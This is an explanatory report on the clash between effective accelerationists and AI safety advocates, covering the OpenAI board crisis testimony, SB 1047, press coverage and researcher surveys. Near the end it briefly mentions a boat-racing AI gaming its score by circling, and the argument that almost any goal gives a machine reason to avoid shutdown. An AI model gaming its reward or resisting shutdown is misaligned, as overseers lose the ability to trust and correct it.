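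Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. She wasn't campaigning to slow AI down either. She testified, according to Khaleej Times, that Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a better justification. Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check her stories with the other people involved, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

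Sutskever's financial interests make some of this more credible. He held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had little to gain by repeating that its chief executive had lied. Those interests give more reason to be cautious about his recollections of Toner and Anthropic, which suited OpenAI's defence and answered its lawyer's questions.

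#### Where safety came in

Safety did come up, mostly because the directors said Altman had misled people about it. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* that Murati testified he had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model. Sutskever's memo includes a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board. He relied on Murati for this too, and admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

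A director can object to a false statement about a safety review without thinking the model is dangerous or wanting to delay it, so WilmerHale's finding and Toner's complaints can both be right. But a director who expects AI to become extremely dangerous has more reason to insist on accurate information. McCauley testified that the board had begun to doubt its oversight of the company just when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

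Toner gave the jury a similar account, describing "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", which concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denied it, speaking in court of "misunderstandings" and saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to his directors.

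### What the industry believed

Few people in San Francisco waited for the evidence before taking sides. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds quotes a young founder, Christian Lewis, who eight hours after the dismissal called it a "doomer terrorist opening salvo". Andreessen tweeted "E/Acc!" and Verdon wrote that no one would trust doomers ever again. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI.

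Altman was an odd hero for accelerationists. He had spent part of 2023 warning politicians about AI, and in May he had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The employees' revolt is also poor evidence of e/acc's strength. A source told The Free Press that almost all of those who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset", but they had other reasons to make that threat. Many owned shares they were about to sell, and Murati thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, had in 2019 firmly opposed commercializing AI because he feared the incentives would harm safety. Yet two days after the crisis ended, Achiam (2023) defended Altman's safety record as "far from perfect" but much better than the likely alternatives, and disclosed that he would profit if OpenAI did well.

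The belief that effective altruists had staged a coup hurt the movement, partly because its reputation was already poor. Its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022 after he used customers' money for other purposes. He had said he was getting rich to give the money away. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, two weeks before Altman's dismissal. Critics could now point to the fraud at FTX and the near-collapse of OpenAI within about a year. People who went to the movement's conferences and lived in its group houses began to avoid calling themselves effective altruists.

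The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days that critics of effective altruism could not agree on what was wrong with it. He wrote that socialists saw effective altruists as money-obsessed capitalists, while Silicon Valley saw them as authoritarian regulators. He estimated that the movement's donations had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from diseases such as malaria. This was a fair defence of the charity work, but it did little to answer people who objected to the movement's influence over AI.

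Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc was "a balm for researchers" paid enormous sums to automate other people's jobs, because it cast them as heroes. Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, thought many e/acc followers either did not believe in the threat of extinction "or think that it's okay". Hendrycks concluded from the crisis that competition between companies would shape AI whatever anyone's ideology. The events partly support him. The non-profit's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out once Microsoft offered the staff jobs.

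### Verdon, Leahy and defensive technology

In early 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI safety company Conjecture, for nearly three hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy was an awkward opponent for e/acc because he had co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built language models and gave them away. He pressed Verdon on whether any technology should be off limits, and they discussed examples such as leaded petrol and publishing the blueprints of an F-16 fighter jet. Leahy argued that growth is not the same as what people value, and that society needs institutions able to stop dangerous things. Verdon was more afraid of the institutions, and wanted power spread widely enough for people, companies and governments to keep one another in check.

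Much of this disagreement depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If a thousand groups have powerful AI and each can protect itself easily, spreading the technology makes everyone safer from a tyrant. If one of them can start a pandemic that the other 999 can't stop, spreading it makes everyone less safe. Verdon was calmer in the debate than his online persona, but two days later he was posting videos edited to make Leahy look creepy.

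On 27 November 2023, less than a week after the OpenAI crisis ended, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has made life vastly better and that delaying it does harm. But he thought AI might be an exception because it could replace humans as the most capable species on Earth. He disliked both a race to build it and a world government that would stop such a race. He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* stands mainly for "defensive", though he also connected it with decentralization and democracy.

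Buterin proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them. His examples included vaccines and cleaner indoor air to guard against pandemics, software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws, and tools that help the public judge contested claims without a central censor. Many effective altruists already funded such work, and libertarians could support it because it does not depend on trusting a government.

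The weakness of Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism is that the same discovery often helps both attackers and defenders. Biologists need to understand a virus to make a vaccine, and an AI that finds flaws in software can help either the software's owner or a thief. Defences may also arrive too late if AI advances faster than they do. Buterin, who still called himself a techno-optimist, conceded some of this in January 2025 and suggested that governments prepare a way to pause AI in an emergency by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

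### From Sacramento to Washington

In 2024 the two sides fought over a bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed it, and Hendrycks's organization helped to sponsor it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against it, arguing that it would hurt start-ups and discourage companies from publishing their models' weights. Supporters answered that few start-ups spend $100 million to train a single model.

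The two sides in the debate over the bill did not match those in the story of the OpenAI crisis. Altman's OpenAI opposed the bill, but so did several Democratic members of Congress and academics with no connection to e/acc. Musk, whose own company was racing to build AI, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger. E/acc's followers got the result they wanted, but nothing in the public record shows that they caused it. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, also by Wiener, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

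Technology investors expected more from Washington. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, and Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. The investors next wanted to stop states from regulating AI at all, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws.

In *Failing the Future*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that accelerationists were "losing ground" by the spring of 2026. He used "accelerationists" for the whole political camp that wants few rules on AI, which is much wider than Verdon's movement. In his view, this camp had reached a stalemate with Congress by opposing every proposal, and had left friendly politicians with no answer for voters worried about AI. He singled out Leading the Future, a political fund that aimed to frighten legislators away from regulation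 by defeating those who tried it. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator behind a moderate safety law, who used the attacks to raise his profile and attract donations. Leicht warned safety advocates not to celebrate, because he expected populists to write the eventual laws if the two camps could not agree on better ones.

The midterm elections that November fitted the first half of his argument. The newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well, though AI decided few races. Relations between the original opponents had meanwhile improved a little. In July 2026 Verdon, who had once called doomerism a "mind virus", gave an interview at Lighthaven, the Berkeley venue where rationalists and AI safety researchers hold conferences.

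That month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Axios reported that Altman and Musk had backed him. Amodei then proposed mandatory testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", the same charge Verdon had made against the big AI companies in 2023. Altman went further on 30 November, when he and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web. Brockman had been one of the main donors to Leading the Future.

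## How did the press report the divide, and how accurate was it?

Until the OpenAI crisis, most reporters treated e/acc as an oddity. On 28 July 2023 Hasan Chowdhury introduced it in Business Insider as Silicon Valley's favourite obscure theory. According to the newsletter FutureParty, Business Insider defined it as the belief that technology, innovation and capitalism "should be harnessed to drive rapid social change". That definition fits the older, left-wing accelerationism at least as well, and it leaves out AI. FutureParty added that people who used the label might soon influence hiring at the big technology companies, but a tag on some Twitter profiles was weak evidence for that.

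In September The Irish Times (2023) called e/acc the "latest obscure philosophy" of the technology elite, in an article that also mentioned 20-hour fasts and bunkers. In October The Information published a blunter article by Margaux MacColl, "It's a Cult". Global Player's *e/acc*, a podcast episode based on MacColl's article, traced the movement to Nick Land. It described Beff Jezos as the movement's mascot and an enigmatic "tech founder", but did not name his company.

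### Seven dancers

Most outlets that wrote about the "Keep AI Open" party in November relied on The San Francisco Standard for Grimes's criticism of the event, and some repeated the paper's count of seven dancers among more than 300 guests. The Fader joked that "crowd" might be too generous a word for her audience. Exclaim!, which also relied on the Standard, described a "packed nightclub". A month later Roose wrote in the Times that the crowd danced to Grimes's set, and in March 2024 The New Yorker said everybody began dancing as soon as she started to play.

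These accounts can all be true. A nightclub can be packed with people standing around talking, and Business Insider counted seven dancers before Grimes's set, while the Times and The New Yorker described the set itself. No one seems to have counted again once she was playing, so "everybody" is probably imprecise. Depending on which moment is described, the guests come across as either awkward engineers at a badly judged party or a movement on the rise. The New Yorker put Grimes's warning directly before the first beat, which made the guests appear to hear it and carry on regardless.

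Some music sites made a more serious mistake. Stereogum called the party "the OpenAI event", and Exclaim! described Grimes in its headline as scolding "OpenAI partygoers". The party was a protest against OpenAI. A reader who saw only those words would have thought Grimes was telling OpenAI's staff to be more careful, when she was talking to people who already found OpenAI too cautious.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman eleven days later, e/acc became one side of a much bigger news story. Within two days, Fortune (2023) wrote that a tension between accelerationists and doomers had been "embedded into OpenAI's structure before exploding". A non-profit board in charge of a fast-growing company was bound to cause friction, but Fortune explained the dismissal before anyone outside the board knew the reasons. Later testimony was mostly about Altman's honesty.

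### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023, Emily Baker-White of Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. Forbes had matched things Jezos said about himself with public facts about Verdon. Jezos had also talked for hours in Twitter Spaces, and Verdon had given recorded lectures under his own name, so Catalin Grigoras, a forensic audio specialist at the University of Colorado Denver, was able to compare the voices for Forbes. He found it nearly three million times more likely that the speaker in one Jezos recording was Verdon than that it was anyone else.

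A figure like that measures how much better the recording fits Verdon than it fits a random stranger. Among eight billion people, the voice alone would still leave a few thousand candidates. Almost none of them would also be a Canadian quantum physicist who had left Google to start a company, so the combined evidence was very strong, and Verdon then confirmed the identification.

Verdon gave his side a few weeks later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He had kept his legal name, his company and his Twitter account separate. He said the reporter who first approached him knew only part of the story, but colleagues at Forbes then pooled their notes. According to Verdon, they went through filings with the US financial regulator, looked at his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He said he announced his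 company and revealed his identity "because they had me cornered at that point."

#### The case for publishing

Forbes said that naming Verdon was in the public interest because his influence was growing. Verdon took this to mean that he had just reached 50,000 followers, but there was better evidence of his influence. Andreessen and Tan had endorsed his movement, and he told Fridman that executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought about any move they may take". The Free Press reported that, shortly after the article appeared, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference that the government could not embrace "effective acceleration" with AI because it was too dangerous.

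The best argument for publishing Verdon's name is that he had not disclosed his stake in the rules he campaigned against. Forbes could perhaps have reported that Jezos ran an AI hardware start-up without naming him, but there were few such companies, and online sleuths would probably have identified him within a day.

#### The case against

Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires and has also worked for Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, wrote the angriest response, *Thot Police*. He pointed out that Americans have published political arguments under false names since the country's founding, and argued that people without power need anonymity most, because they can lose their jobs for an unpopular opinion. He also objected to how Forbes brought up Land's racism in an article about Verdon, who in Solana's view had never posted anything racist. Solana had obtained some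 of Baker-White's emails and said they showed that she and her editors had settled on the public-interest argument together. He concluded that Forbes wanted to scare other anonymous accounts away from Andreessen and Tan.

His claim about the motive is a guess, but the complaint about Land is partly fair. Verdon did borrow from Land's account of capitalism, so a reporter had good reason to mention Land, but Land's views on race were not evidence of Verdon's.

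Solana's defence of Verdon does not fit well with Verdon's own. Solana called him a man with "so little influence or power" that no one needed to know his name, whereas Verdon said he was "speaking truth to power" and that the powerful had been listening. Verdon feared that executives would now know where to apply pressure, and he had wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his job or his record. That is a good reason to write anonymously about thermodynamics, but a weaker one for someone about to sell AI chips to write anonymously about whether the government should license them.

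People also disagreed about what "doxxing" means. Some journalists use it only for publishing a home address or phone number, and Fridman had thought it meant revealing where someone lives. Solana replied that dictionary definitions include revealing a real name, and that the argument was in any case a distraction from whether people have a right to speak anonymously. Fortune used both terms, writing that Forbes had published an article "identifying (or “doxing”) him".

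CoinDesk, which covers cryptocurrency, an industry where many founders use pseudonyms, has a stricter rule than most news outlets on naming people against their will. Its reporters may do so only when the public has a "compelling interest in knowing", and "human interest" is not enough. Verdon's follower count and jokes would not justify naming him under that policy, but his undisclosed business arguably would.

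The unmasking seems to have done Beff Jezos little harm. Studio Dirt soon gave his following as 67,100, about a third more than before. Forbes had also let him explain himself, and he came across as milder than his posts. In a newsletter item that week, *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, Deana described him as in on the joke and said he had paid for his start-up with profits from NFTs, a kind of digital collectible. Forbes could not have known how things would turn out, so the outcome doesn't settle whether it was right to publish.

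Some of Verdon's opponents had been through something similar with the press. In 2020 Scott Alexander took down his blog, Slate Star Codex, because a New York Times reporter intended to print his surname, which he had kept from his psychiatric patients.

### How the two camps took shape

In his Times column of 10 December, Roose compared e/acc with the Extropians, an older group of Californian futurists whose name Verdon's company echoes. He also quoted Peter S. Park, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI." Roose wrote that the movement wanted AI to develop with "no guardrails or gatekeepers". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023) repeated the phrase the same day.

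This summarized the slogans fairly, but Verdon's own position was more complicated. Fridman read him four proposals from a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. Verdon thought it arbitrary to make companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He also said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. Liability is a guardrail, but it is poorly suited to the danger his opponents feared, human extinction, because no one would survive to sue.

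The Free Press drew the sharpest line between the camps. In an article published on 19 December, Julia Steinberg wrote that e/acc had won at OpenAI while effective altruists dominated the debate in Washington. She interviewed e/acc supporters whom the other coverage had missed, including people outside AI, and her article is the best record of why they joined. It is less reliable on OpenAI and the technology. Steinberg wrote that 770 employees had threatened to quit, which was roughly the whole staff, called Extropic a quantum computing company, and described chatbots as showing early signs of "a mind of its own".

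Business Insider's tone had also changed by then. In a 30 December headline, reproduced in Language Log's *Effective X*, it wrote that the movement "doesn't care if humans are replaced by AI" as long as its members make money from it. The headline had some basis, because Verdon had said he had no special loyalty to biology. But he had also told Fridman that the most likely future was one in which people augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological machines.

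In March 2024 The New Yorker published Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers", which mostly follows Katja Grace and her friends in Berkeley. Marantz also spoke to Benjamin Hampikian, who remembered talking in Twitter Spaces in 2021, before the group had a name. Hampikian still considered himself a co-founder of e/acc, but said Verdon had blocked him for calling the "thermodynamic God" meme dumb. Marantz was more careful about OpenAI than most reporters. He quoted someone familiar with the board's thinking, who said it fired the chief executive for reasons to do with governing him, not because of any immediate threat to humanity.

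The two camps that reporters described were real. Verdon told Fridman that "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology", meaning the wish to slow AI down, and The Independent quoted him as writing, "Acceleration or death are the only two options." A reporter who interviewed the loudest people on each side would have heard them describe the divide as a war.

The press also came to use the label more loosely. The New Atlantis presented accelerationism as a response to years of gloom about technology in general, with AI safety only one of its targets, while Mother Jones dismissed it as "a trendy new phrase passing itself off as an ideology". 404 Media's later article *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied the term "effective accelerationists" to much of the leadership of big technology companies, some of which Verdon had accused of seeking regulatory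 capture.

### Are they really one ideology?

Some critics thought the press had put the divide in the wrong place. In *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in Truthdig, Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, asked readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet across. Torres put effective altruism and e/acc about an inch apart, and both about three feet from AI ethics, which studies harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, mistreatment of workers and disinformation.

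Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for what they see as one family of beliefs: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but many of their members hope that technology will transform human beings and spread intelligent life through space. Torres regards e/acc as a close relative. Gebru told The New Yorker that the same people, funded by the same billionaires, alternate between selling utopia and selling doom. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, thought both labels gave people in the industry an easy way to present themselves as a "deep-thinking do-gooder".

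They are right about much of this. Both camps expect AGI to be the most important event in history, and many people in both would welcome digital minds and a civilization that fills the galaxy. But the distances on Torres's map depend on what it measures. If it measured views on how strictly governments should control AI companies, e/acc would be at one end, and many doomers and AI ethicists would be fairly close together at the other.

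The two camps' shared assumptions also don't settle which of them is right about the risk. Two geologists who studied under the same professor and agree that a volcano is active can still disagree about whether to evacuate the town, and residents need to know which of them is right. If AGI is impossible or very far off, both camps are wasting their time, but critics have to show that with arguments about AI rather than about who its believers associate with.

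The charge that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is easier to test. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't show how the same stories affect legislators' time or donors' money, which are harder than worry to divide between causes.

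### What AI researchers thought

In late 2023, while reporters were describing two camps, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports that about 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

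Nearly half of those who expected a good outcome still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Slightly more people wanted AI to progress faster than wanted it to progress slower, and about a quarter were happy with the current speed. Someone who expects AI to go well, sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster and would keep the current speed doesn't belong in either camp.

These numbers are evidence of opinion, and fairly weak evidence. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world. The wording also mattered a great deal. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but when asked the nearly identical question of when machines could do every human job, they gave even odds only by 2116. Grace is worried about AI herself, which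 is a reason to look closely at the questions, but she published results that suited both sides.

A smaller, newer survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found something more like two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for the doomers' argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to avoid shutdown. Much of the disagreement therefore came from people who had never heard that argument, though hearing it would not necessarily have persuaded them.

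### Complaints from the doomers

The doomers had their own objections to the coverage. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer who appears in the New Yorker article, wrote a response to it. According to *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (Covarrubias, 2024), a post on the effective altruists' forum, Crowley mostly objected that the magazine had focused on the people it interviewed at the expense of their ideas. Agustín Covarrubias himself thought the article was "surprisingly good" and found it honest, balanced and funny.

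Crowley's complaint is partly fair, because someone could finish the article with a clear picture of the doomers but only a rough idea of why they might be right. Marantz did include Crowley's own two-step summary of the doomers' argument, and he explained how a system can pursue the wrong goal, using the example of an AI that racked up points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles. But readers learned at least as much about a guest with sparkly toenails who unfolded a lawn chair in Grace's living room and closed his eyes, and about who was dating whom.

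The eccentricity was real, though, and people inside the scene wrote about it too. Alexander has made fun of it for years in a series of comic stories about Bay Area house parties. The tenth, Astral Codex Ten's *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party*, starts from the investor Paul Graham's remark that every city sends its residents a message. New York's is that you should make more money, while San Francisco's is that "you should pierce the veil", delivered in a chorus of hissing and chittering with a faint Sumerian accent.
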